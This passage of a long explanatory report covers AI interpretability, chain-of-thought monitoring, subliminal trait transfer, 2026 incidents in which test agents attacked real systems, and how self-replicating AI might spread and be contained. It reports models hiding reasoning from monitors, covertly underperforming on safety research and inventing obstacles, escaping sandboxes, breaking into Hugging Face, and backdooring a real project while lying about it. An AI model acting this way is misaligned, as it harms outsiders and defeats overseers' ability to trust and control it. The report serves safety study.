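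The descriptions can also be false. Some mention details that don't appear in the text the model was reading, and mistakes about the model's reasoning would be harder to catch. A description can get a good reconstruction score even if some of its sentences are wrong, because the score only shows that the description as a whole carries information about the activations. The method also takes too much computation for Anthropic to watch its agents continuously. If each description took 300 tokens, describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would take 3 million.

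### The argument over readable neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire reopened the question of whether neural networks can be fully understood. He had helped establish the view that neurons mix unrelated concepts, but in his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* he argues that he and other researchers misread the evidence. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he now thinks the neuron detects V-shaped outlines, including those of flames and foxes.

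Cammarata found similar cases in language models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his account of a neuron that responded mainly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The decoded addresses and the translated Bengali also contained "pr" words. A neuron can respond in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata counts each direction as a separate "pole". In a preliminary audit of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function and about 7% had two related functions. He couldn't yet explain 2% to 4%.

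GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 307,200 neurons. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of them in 2023, and now judges that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sampling error is only about four percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is over what counts as one meaning. Someone who tries hard enough can find a common thread in almost any list of examples, so a description is most useful if it predicts how the neuron responds to texts nobody has yet looked at.

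Nanda thinks that Cammarata's definition is too loose and that some of his examples still look like mixtures. Nanda's deeper objection is that even if every neuron had a clear meaning, a harmful plan might exist only in a combination, such as the neuron for pointed objects firing together with one for socks. Cammarata would reply that each neuron researchers explain narrows the possibilities for its neighbours, so the work gets easier as they explain more. He suggests that this might be most of what researchers need, but calls that suggestion highly speculative. The technical paper meant to support his essay had not appeared when he published it.

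### Whether written reasoning is honest

A chain of thought seems to avoid all this difficulty, since anyone can read it. But it helps only if it reflects what determined the answer, a property that researchers call faithfulness. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested this with planted hints:

1. They gave a model a multiple-choice question and recorded its answer.
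2. They asked again with a hint attached, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option.
3. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. When the hint was worded as if it came from unauthorised access to a computer system, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that allowed cheating. The models exploited the flaw in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

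*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models without planted hints, because such hints are artificial. Models answered separately whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Some answered yes both times and gave a plausible argument for each answer. The rate ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with written reasoning. These low rates don't contradict Anthropic's much worse results, because the method detects unfaithful reasoning only when a model's two answers conflict.

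Faithfulness also varies with the kind of influence. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The paper distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is how well someone reading the reasoning can detect what the model is doing. A chain of thought can omit the decisive factor even if every sentence in it is true. But a monitor doesn't need a complete account to catch an agent whose reasoning mentions stealing a password.

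### Why hard tasks can force reasoning into the open

The hints in Anthropic's test were easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing out any working, so it can give the same answer without mentioning the professor in its written reasoning. Complicated reasoning is different because of how current models calculate.

Suppose a model has 100 layers. Each token passes through them in order, and a layer can use results from lower layers at earlier tokens, but never from higher ones. No hidden chain of calculation can be more than 100 layers long, however long the text is. To continue beyond that, the model has to write a token, which enters at the bottom layer and carries the calculation forward. A model doing a task that takes thousands of dependent steps must therefore leave part of its working in the text.

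METR tested this idea in August 2025 by replacing the easy hints with ones that took several steps of calculation to decode. The models' reasoning then almost always showed the decoding. This is good news for catching elaborate schemes, such as a long attempt to escape from a secure network. Reading a model's reasoning gives less protection against a single harmful choice that needs no working, and models need to write down less as they learn to do more within one pass through their layers.

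In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called monitoring a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity", which they thought could disappear in several ways. The paper had 41 authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other organisations. They asked developers to measure how monitorable their models are, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

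Training a model on its reasoning is a tempting mistake. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave out the intention but kept cheating. A developer who used this method would see the warning signs disappear and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating.

Models could also reason without words, and a person reading the transcript would see none of that reasoning. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 131,072 carries 17 bits of information, while 8,000 activations at 16 bits each take up 128,000 bits. A model that fed its activations straight back into its first layer, rather than writing a token, could keep far more of its intermediate work, and the limit of 100 layers would no longer apply. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to try it.

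Even reasoning in words may drift away from ordinary English if training rewards only the final answer. OpenAI and Apollo found that some models used words such as "marinade", "overshadow" and "watchers" far too often in their reasoning, with meanings that were hard to determine.

### The Facebook bots of 2017

In *Deal or No Deal?*, a study by Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, programs bargained over how to share out books, hats and balls. When the researchers trained two bots against each other, the reward depended only on the deal and not on correct English, and the bots began to produce lines such as "balls have zero to me to me to me to me". In the summer of 2017, newspapers reported that Facebook had shut down the two bots in alarm because they had invented a secret language. That report, the best-known story about machine language, was wrong in its main point.

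The researchers wanted bots that could bargain with people, so they changed the training. They had one bot practise against a fixed model trained on human conversations, which kept the bot's English intact. The project continued and Facebook published the code. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, protested at the time that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as unplugging an AI. The bots were not hiding anything, and nobody lost control of them. The episode shows, on a very small scale, the drift away from ordinary English that worries people who rely on chains of thought.

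### Measurements on the models of 2026

Reasoning has since become harder to monitor in at least one important family of models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it reported that the model's chain of thought was substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* gives figures from more than 13,000 tasks that tested whether a model could alter its written reasoning when instructed to. For reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%.

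Like most tests of self-copying, these experiments measure what models can do when instructed. Astra also changed its reasoning without instruction. Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that telling the model about the monitoring made it write less. In some successful simulated attacks, the transcript contained only commands and no reasoning. But the limit set by hard tasks still seemed to hold to some extent. Bensinger (2026), in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, reports that Astra could not yet hide its methods consistently on more complicated problems.

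The cause is disputed. The news site The Information reported that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that raises ability but conceals reasoning. Jakub Pachocki called the report "confused" without explaining what was wrong with it. But Anthropic has seen a related change. Lindsey writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Greater ability alone may cause this, since a stronger model can solve problems without the written steps that a weaker one needed.

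In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's November report on the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. It was even better at evading monitoring in some tests and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that met the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. So the models most useful for building their successors are becoming harder to supervise by reading their workings and reasoning.

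OpenAI researchers noticed Astra abandoning working solutions and reporting nonexistent obstacles when they gave it safety research to do. In a follow-up experiment quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 16% of the items on a hidden checklist when the researchers presented a task as work on AI capabilities, and about 10% when they presented a matching task as safety research. Most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them.

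Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of a strategy, although this looks like sabotage. Astra may have treated the safety tasks as suspicious, because they often involve deception or attacks, and done them with less effort instead of refusing. This explanation is plausible and fits the finding that an instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. Either way, the damage would be much the same for a laboratory that relies on AI to make AI safer.

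In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra triggered about half as many serious warnings as GPT-5.6 Sol. This could mean that Astra behaves better, or partly that its misconduct is harder to see, and the count alone isn't enough to tell which. Written reasoning is still very useful when it exists. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who led an outside analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, said the investigation would have been much harder without the agents' chains of thought.

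### Traits hidden in training data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that a model's text can carry a preference that readers cannot see, even if they read everything the model writes. They instructed a model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. After removing anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they trained a copy of the original model, the student, on the lists. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training.

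The same thing happened with a more serious trait. The researchers took a teacher that had become malicious after training on insecure code, removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists, and trained a student on what remained. The student gave harmful answers to harmless questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students trained on a normal teacher's numbers.

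The effect requires teacher and student to start from the same weights, or very similar ones, a condition that popular accounts often omit. To see why, suppose a model has two weights, and its output is the first weight times the first input plus the second weight times the second input. Teacher and student both start with weights of 1 and 1, and the teacher's change to 1.2 and 1.1 when it acquires a trait. On inputs of 1 and 2, the student's output is 3 and the teacher's is 3.4. Training the student to close this gap raises each weight in proportion to its input, for instance to 1.04 and 1.08. Both weights have moved towards the teacher's, although the inputs had nothing to do with the trait.

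Cloud and colleagues proved that a small enough training step of this kind never moves the student away from a teacher with the same starting point, whatever the data. In a large network with a different starting point, the same weight has a different role, so matching the teacher's numbers doesn't necessarily transfer the trait. In the experiments, the trait generally did not pass between unrelated models. It did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which share a starting point, according to OpenAI.

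This condition limits the effect to models with shared ancestry, which makes it much less alarming than a secret message that any AI could read. But developers often train new models on the output of older ones, and models in one family may have the same starting weights. A flaw could therefore reach a successor through data that had passed every filter. Developers can reduce the risk by generating the data with an unrelated model, or by testing the new model's behaviour instead of relying on inspecting its training data.

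### Whether understanding is catching up

Dario Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* described a race between interpretability and AI's growing capabilities. *Tracing Thought in Language Models*, a newsletter introduction to Anthropic's tracing work, quotes his remark that the makers' lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". He hoped that interpretability would one day work like a medical scan for models, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He feared that AI equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before such a scan was ready.

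People who think understanding is catching up can point out that better AI also makes better tools for interpreting models. Cammarata used modern AI systems to help him interpret GPT-2 XL, and natural language autoencoders depend on models that can write good explanations. If stronger models can do most of the labour, the size of a network matters less than it did when people labelled neurons by hand. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives steam engines as a precedent. Engineers built them long before anyone understood them, and the effort to explain them led to thermodynamics.

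The steam engine is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because measuring an engine doesn't change how it runs, whereas Astra wrote less when researchers told it about the monitoring. GPT-2 XL was also seven years old by the time Cammarata could interpret most of the neurons he sampled from it. His result for Qwen3-32B came much sooner, about a year and a half after that model's release, but it rests on a preliminary audit. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a pioneer of the field, has warned that a large part of a neural network may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

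The evidence currently favours the view that understanding is falling behind. Developers have relied mainly on reading what models write, and OpenAI's measurements show that this method now reveals less. The tools for looking inside models are improving quickly but started from a low level, and they work best when researchers already know what to look for. Amodei's goal was to detect most problems by 2027. In Anthropic's test with a planted motive, its best new tool found the problem at most 15% of the time, in a small model that was more than a year old.

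## Incidents in which AI agents went beyond their limits

Developers can't reliably find a harmful tendency by looking inside a model, so they sometimes learn of it only from what an agent does. In July 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents in their hacking tests had attacked real computers or people outside the test. In all three cases the agent's task was to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. The testers had switched off safeguards that protect the public versions of the models so they could measure the models' full ability.

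### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to find and use a flaw in a piece of software. The agents worked in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) with no internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages and was connected to the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents used previously unknown flaws in the service to get online. They also used it as a message board to share discoveries, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

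Some agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and keys for several internal systems, and downloaded four private code repositories and some private data. Tech Wire Asia (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

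The agents gained nothing from the break-in. Most of them had already got the correct flag by cheating. They kept looking for the intended solution because they had read the public version of ExploitGym's marking code, which also checks whether an agent found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's version did not include that check.

The tasks were part of the problem, because persistence is useful in an agent only when a task can be solved. They included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some agents, however, read the message board, objected that the others were hacking, and left. One stopped because it doubted that the attack was allowed, then resumed when another agent posted "GO".

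OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get online during training. Around this time an internal team sees some of the activity. |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board. They advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take the package service offline and later rebuild it. |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume. |
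| 8 July | Agents are online again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident. |
| 19 July | A third alert, about OpenAI's own systems, leads staff to stop the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the Hugging Face incident. |

The third alert came eight days after the break-in began and nearly eight weeks after staff had first seen agents on the internet. By then agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) notes that OpenAI had described a separate escape a day before it disclosed this one. In the separate escape, a pre-release model had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

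### Anthropic's tests with an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 test runs found three incidents, each with a different model. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the tests, had left the machines connected.

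| Model | What it did | Harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target | Stolen credentials and user data, deleted records | The model recognised that the company was real but did not stop for that reason |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package in a public registry | 15 real systems ran it, and the model entered a security company's database | The registry's automatic checks removed the package after about an hour |
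| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorised access to that company's systems | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic found it about three months later, on 24 July. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

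Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, which was correct. The research model decided to stop, but when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same transcript, it carried on with the attack in most attempts.

### The attack on a real project

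UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten runs used Mythos 5 and the other used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had connected the test to the internet on purpose, so that agents could download tools, and had not told them to leave outsiders alone.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 searched GitHub for anything related to the exercise and chose an unrelated project. The agent spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into the project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It hid the code behind a working bug fix and created fake users to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied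 it, rewrote the history of its changes and vouched for itself from a second account.

SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the bystander was a student at the University of Texas at Dallas. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI learned of the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing traffic. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but it conceded that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

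### Resistance to limits or poor security

Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier to get online. Anthropic's used a connection that nobody knew was open, and AISI's used one that was intentionally open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported no case of a model breaking out of the company's own sandboxes to reach forbidden outside resources. This may be due as much to a lack of opportunity as to restraint. In Anthropic's later simulations, Mythos 5 was more willing to leave its sandbox than the other models tested.

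OpenAI called its case a "warning shot", and the events give some support to the view that AI systems are starting to resist limits. OpenAI's agents were back online three days after staff took the package service offline. Some had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting passwords and access for the group.

There is also a good case for blaming the companies' security. OpenAI monitored the chains of thought of many agents, but not of these. It estimates that its current monitors, which it improved with hindsight, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI also found that adding the harness and instructions from the public ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same kind of test. Gan, an expert quoted by Chan Ho-him of the Associated Press, sees the problem as one of governance, meaning which powers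 people give an AI system and which actions need approval.

Anthropic began with the second explanation and moved towards the first. In July it judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", because Claude had repeatedly stated that its targets were simulated. In September it regretted relying on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the incidents partly to "recklessness" and "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

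The two explanations are compatible. Proper isolation would probably have prevented all these attacks, but weak isolation doesn't explain why agents that got online went on to attack strangers. The agents resisted the limits that kept them from finishing a task, and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* interprets the OpenAI case this way. The published summaries describe no agent that tried to stop people from switching it off.

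### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 might have attacked the GitHub project because it honestly mistook the maintainer for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this at AISI. When a long transcript no longer fits into a model's input, the harness replaces it with a summary, and the researchers edited that summary:

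1. They took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona".
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, and that the internet was real.
3. They let the model continue, while a simulator with no internet access made up the results of its actions.
4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

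With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions, so a mistaken belief can't fully explain its behaviour. When the researchers also added a section that told it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers also collected 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, which many human programmers use. All 15 favoured carrying on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewards it when it helps a model finish a task, but they could not confirm this without more information about Anthropic's training. Such reasoning can also mislead monitors that read chains of thought. One of Anthropic's new monitors missed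 the malicious package because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Other models behaved better, at least in tests. In Anthropic's own replays of the GitHub case, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so 0% to 13% of the time, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. In 100 similar scenarios that AISI invented, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and six other models in 8% or fewer.

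Among the Claude models released after Mythos 5, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs and the others in less than 1% or not at all. But these models also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of their conduct, so they may have become better behaved or only better at recognising tests. Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

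### Gaps in the record

Most of what is publicly known about these cases comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR and Redwood Research published an independent study of the OpenAI agents, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents. Anthropic has released the transcript of the malicious package case but kept the others private to protect the victims. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI don't estimate the losses from the attacks. The companies have also published few details of how they trained the models, so the suspected cause is hard for outsiders to check.

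Regulators may learn more. By mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, The Next Web reported, citing Euronews. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not cover such tests because it exempts research.

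### Copies outside the laboratory

As of 5 December 2026, no public report describes an AI system sustaining copies of itself outside a laboratory. Anthropic states that Claude did not copy itself out in any of the three incidents it disclosed in July, and OpenAI's summary does not mention any agent copying its weights. UK AISI said on 4 August that it saw "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios", but it was referring to unsanctioned actions in general. None of the three organisations describes searching the wider internet for replicators, so a small one could exist unreported.

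The incidents showed that an attack can outlast the agent that starts it. At AISI, one agent left instructions and login details that later agents found and used. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. This did not require moving any model weights. But all these agents ran on their testers' computers, so staff could end the activity by stopping the runs.

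### Why the incidents give no rate

A rate requires a number of cases and a number of runs in which a case could have occurred, with equally careful checks on all of them. The published figures give wildly different answers:

| Search | Runs with an incident | Runs or transcripts searched | Apparent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's July test | 10 | 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 | 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
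| Anthropic's wider search | 7 | About 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

AISI's runs all involved a hard hacking exercise with an open connection and reduced safeguards. Anthropic's wider search included many tests unrelated to hacking, but neither collection resembles ordinary use. The cases are also not independent, because OpenAI's agents influenced one another and a single agent took most of the 19 actions at AISI. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The Hacker News calls that split "a count, not a rate", because AISI has not established that it tested the two models under matching conditions.

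The number of known cases also depends on who looks for them. Anthropic started its search only after OpenAI's disclosure, and Järviniemi and colleagues cite further incidents that Meta and Google disclosed in August and September. The many reports within a few months could mean that agents were misbehaving more often, that companies were searching harder, or both. Simulated scenarios give rates, such as the 60% for Mythos 5, but those apply only to situations like those the researchers invented.

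## Whether a spreading AI could be stopped

Staff could end these incidents by stopping their own test runs, but a replicator's copies would run on machines owned by many different people, so no single organisation could switch them all off. Defenders could still stop the replicator by removing copies faster than new ones appeared, without having to find every copy at once.

### The condition for growth

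A population of copies grows only if each copy makes, on average, more than one successor before somebody removes it. The average number of successors, R, is the average life of a copy divided by the average time between the new copies it makes. Suppose each copy makes a new one every 3 days:

- If copies last 2 days on average, R is 2/3, or 0.67. The population halves about every 4 days, so 1,000 copies shrink to about 7 in a month.
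- If copies last 6 days on average, R is 2. The population doubles about every 4 days, so 1,000 copies become about 150,000 in a month.

The growth rate is the rate of copying minus the rate of removal, and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate. In the second case, copying at 1/3 a day and removal at 1/6 a day leave growth of 1/6 a day, which gives a doubling time of 4.2 days.

Luck matters while there are few copies. With an R of 2 and removals at random, the descendants of a single copy still die out half the time (a chance of 1/R), because somebody may remove the first few before they reproduce. If ten copies start independently, the chance that all ten lines die out is about one in a thousand. With an R of 0.67, every outbreak dies out, after three copies on average.

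If R stays at 2, the population would recover in about four weeks from a clean-up that removed 99% of its copies. Defenders therefore have to lower R, either by finding copies sooner or by leaving them fewer machines to spread to. If copies search for targets at random, defenders must protect a share of machines equal to 1 − 1/R, which is half of them when R is 2.

Nobody has measured R outside a laboratory, and it could depend more on the scarcity of targets than on the speed of copying. Air and colleagues at Palisade measured 30 to 60 minutes per copy. At that speed, an agent that went unnoticed for ten days, the median detection time, would make 240 to 480 successors if another vulnerable server with a suitable GPU were always within reach. R would then be far higher, and defenders would have to protect more than 99.5% of targets. If a copy found such a server only once a month and lasted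 ten days, R would be about one third.

### From escape to evasion

In 2024 METR described a four-stage threat it called rogue replication: an AI agent's weights escape, and then its copies earn money, obtain computing power and evade shutdown. The scenario grew out of METR's earlier work on autonomous replication. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had warned that copies could spend money to increase their numbers, fine-tune themselves and possibly train more advanced successors.

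A model some months behind the frontier can spread without escaping, because models that capable have been released with open weights. Escape is still a serious obstacle for closed models, although an agent might start unauthorised copies inside the company that owns it. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* suggests that an agent might attempt such a "rogue deployment" because companies train models to pursue solutions aggressively, by whatever means they can find, and extra computing power is often useful. Copies on the company's own chips would not need income or stolen servers, but the company could still cut their power once it noticed them.

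Income matters only if the copies rent their computers. A chip that can run the 27-billion-weight Qwen3.6 rents for $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, so a copy must earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running and about twice that to pay for a second copy as well. A thousand copies would need $9 million to $18 million a year. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, so theft on this scale is possible. But North Korea relies on trained human hackers backed by a state. ChaosGPT, an early AI agent whose user told it to cause harm, achieved nothing.

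The evidence from 2026 changes the assessment of the computing stage most. Palisade's agents took over servers, and the Toronto worm ran its model on its victims' graphics cards. A replicator that can do this does not need to earn money or pass the identity checks that every model in RepliBench failed. Its access to these computers is less secure, though, because their owners may notice the unauthorized use.

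Researchers have the least evidence about evasion, because the main replication experiments had no active defenders. METR judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a 2025 model from OpenAI, posed a low risk of rogue replication. It estimated that the model could complete software tasks that take people about 2 hours 42 minutes with a 50% success rate. METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about four times as long, so the earlier judgement is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

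### Selection among copies

A replicator might get harder to remove as it spread. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies that are better at evading detection, earning money or resisting interference will replace the others. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety predicted more broadly in 2023 that natural selection among AI systems would favour selfish ones. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a capable planner would have a reason to persist from the start, even without selection.

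Selection requires differences that copies inherit, and identical weights provide none. Air and colleagues found that their copies ended up with different folders, start-up scripts and settings, but each agent chose these afresh rather than inheriting them. Copies can inherit notes, instructions and changes to the harness, as well as changes to the weights if an agent can fine-tune them. An agent could also make such changes deliberately, which would be much faster than waiting for useful ones to arise by chance.

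Selection also takes time. In the earlier example, copies reproduce every 3 days and last 6. If a variant that lasts 7 days starts in equal numbers, it needs about 97 days to outnumber the original by ten to one. Unchecked, the original would have grown about ten-million-fold by then, so the supply of machines would run out first.

Strong selection pressure works much faster. If defenders deploy a scanner that removes every copy except the 1% with an altered harness, then with an R of 2 the survivors restore the population to its old size in four weeks, and every copy now has the altered harness. Antibiotics select for resistant bacteria in the same way. But selection for persistence need not make a replicator more destructive, because a copy that uses little power and does no visible damage gives its host's owner the least reason to look for it.

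### How earlier outbreaks ended

Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have been spreading since 1988. People have contained most of the damage but have never learned to eradicate worms reliably. The closest recent case is Kimwolf, although it was a botnet directed by people rather than a pure worm.

| Outbreak | How it spread | What curbed it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris (1988) | Flaws in Unix mail and user-lookup programs, weak passwords | Administrators disconnected machines and installed fixes within days | Nothing significant |
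| Conficker (2008) | A Windows flaw with an existing patch, later also weak passwords and memory sticks | Patches, and companies that registered the web addresses it used | Hundreds of thousands of infected machines a decade later |
| Mirai (2016) | About 60 factory-set logins on cameras and routers | Prosecution of its authors, better passwords | Published code that criminals still adapt |
| WannaCry (2017) | A Windows flaw with an existing patch | An off switch in its code, patches | Infections on unpatched machines |
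| Kimwolf (2025–26) | Services that rent out access to home internet connections | Publicity about its method, the loss of its control servers | Rival botnets that copied the method |

The Morris worm reached an estimated 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but its author feared that administrators would fake the answer, so he made it install itself anyway one time in seven. Copies built up on the same machines and slowed them so much that people noticed. A self-replicating AI that used more of a computer than it needed would risk detection in the same way.

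WannaCry stopped spreading after Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, registered an unowned web address for about $10. The program tried to contact that address before doing anything else and shut down if it got an answer. Hutchins did not know when he registered the address that this would stop WannaCry.

Conficker also relied on web addresses through which its creators could send it instructions. It generated 250 new addresses a day, and security companies registered them first. Its creators then released a version that generated 50,000 a day. Worms have long adapted to defenses in this way, but only after a person wrote the update.

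The Kimwolf botnet infected TV boxes that a home router normally shields from the internet. According to The Hacker News' *Global DDoS Attacks* (2026), it got in through devices already being used to sell access to the connection. Krebs on Security reports that in March 2026 the United States, Canada and Germany took down the infrastructure of Kimwolf and three other botnets, which together had compromised more than three million devices. The network company Lumen blocked nearly 1,000 servers that had controlled Aisuru and then Kimwolf, its successor. SecurityWeek links both botnets to the largest flood of junk traffic on record, at 31.4 terabits a second.

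Several of these remedies would fail against an AI replicator. A copy that carries its own model doesn't need orders from a control server, so blocking those servers would not stop it. An off switch helps only if the designer includes one and the agent doesn't remove it. Prosecutors can punish the person who started an outbreak, but the copies would keep running. Disconnecting a machine, wiping it or changing its password would still work however capable the software is, because these measures remove the computer or the access to it.

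### Patching and isolation

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* argues that patches stopped earlier worms because each worm could exploit only a fixed list of flaws. Suppose there are ten common flaws, and each machine has an independent 10% chance of having each one. About 65% of machines would then have at least one flaw. If everybody fixes one of the ten, a worm that depends on that flaw can't spread, but a worm that can use any of them can still attack about 61% of machines.

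Patches also reach machines too late. The flaw behind WannaCry had a patch two months before the outbreak, but many owners had not installed it. The Toronto worm succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts against the three newly published flaws in its test. Defenders can use the same kind of agent to search their own networks and test patches before an attacker arrives. They have permission and time to do this, but they must fix many weaknesses, and an attacker needs only one.

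Isolation is more promising because it doesn't depend on knowing how the replicator will attack. If a company divides its network so that each computer can reach only the few others it works with, a copy that takes over one soon runs out of targets. The Toronto researchers tested the worst case, a network in which every machine could reach every other. Even so, the worm needed about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because it queried its model hundreds of times per target. WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days. AI worms currently give defenders more time per machine than earlier worms did, though faster chips and smaller models will shorten that time.

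### Detection and emergency brakes

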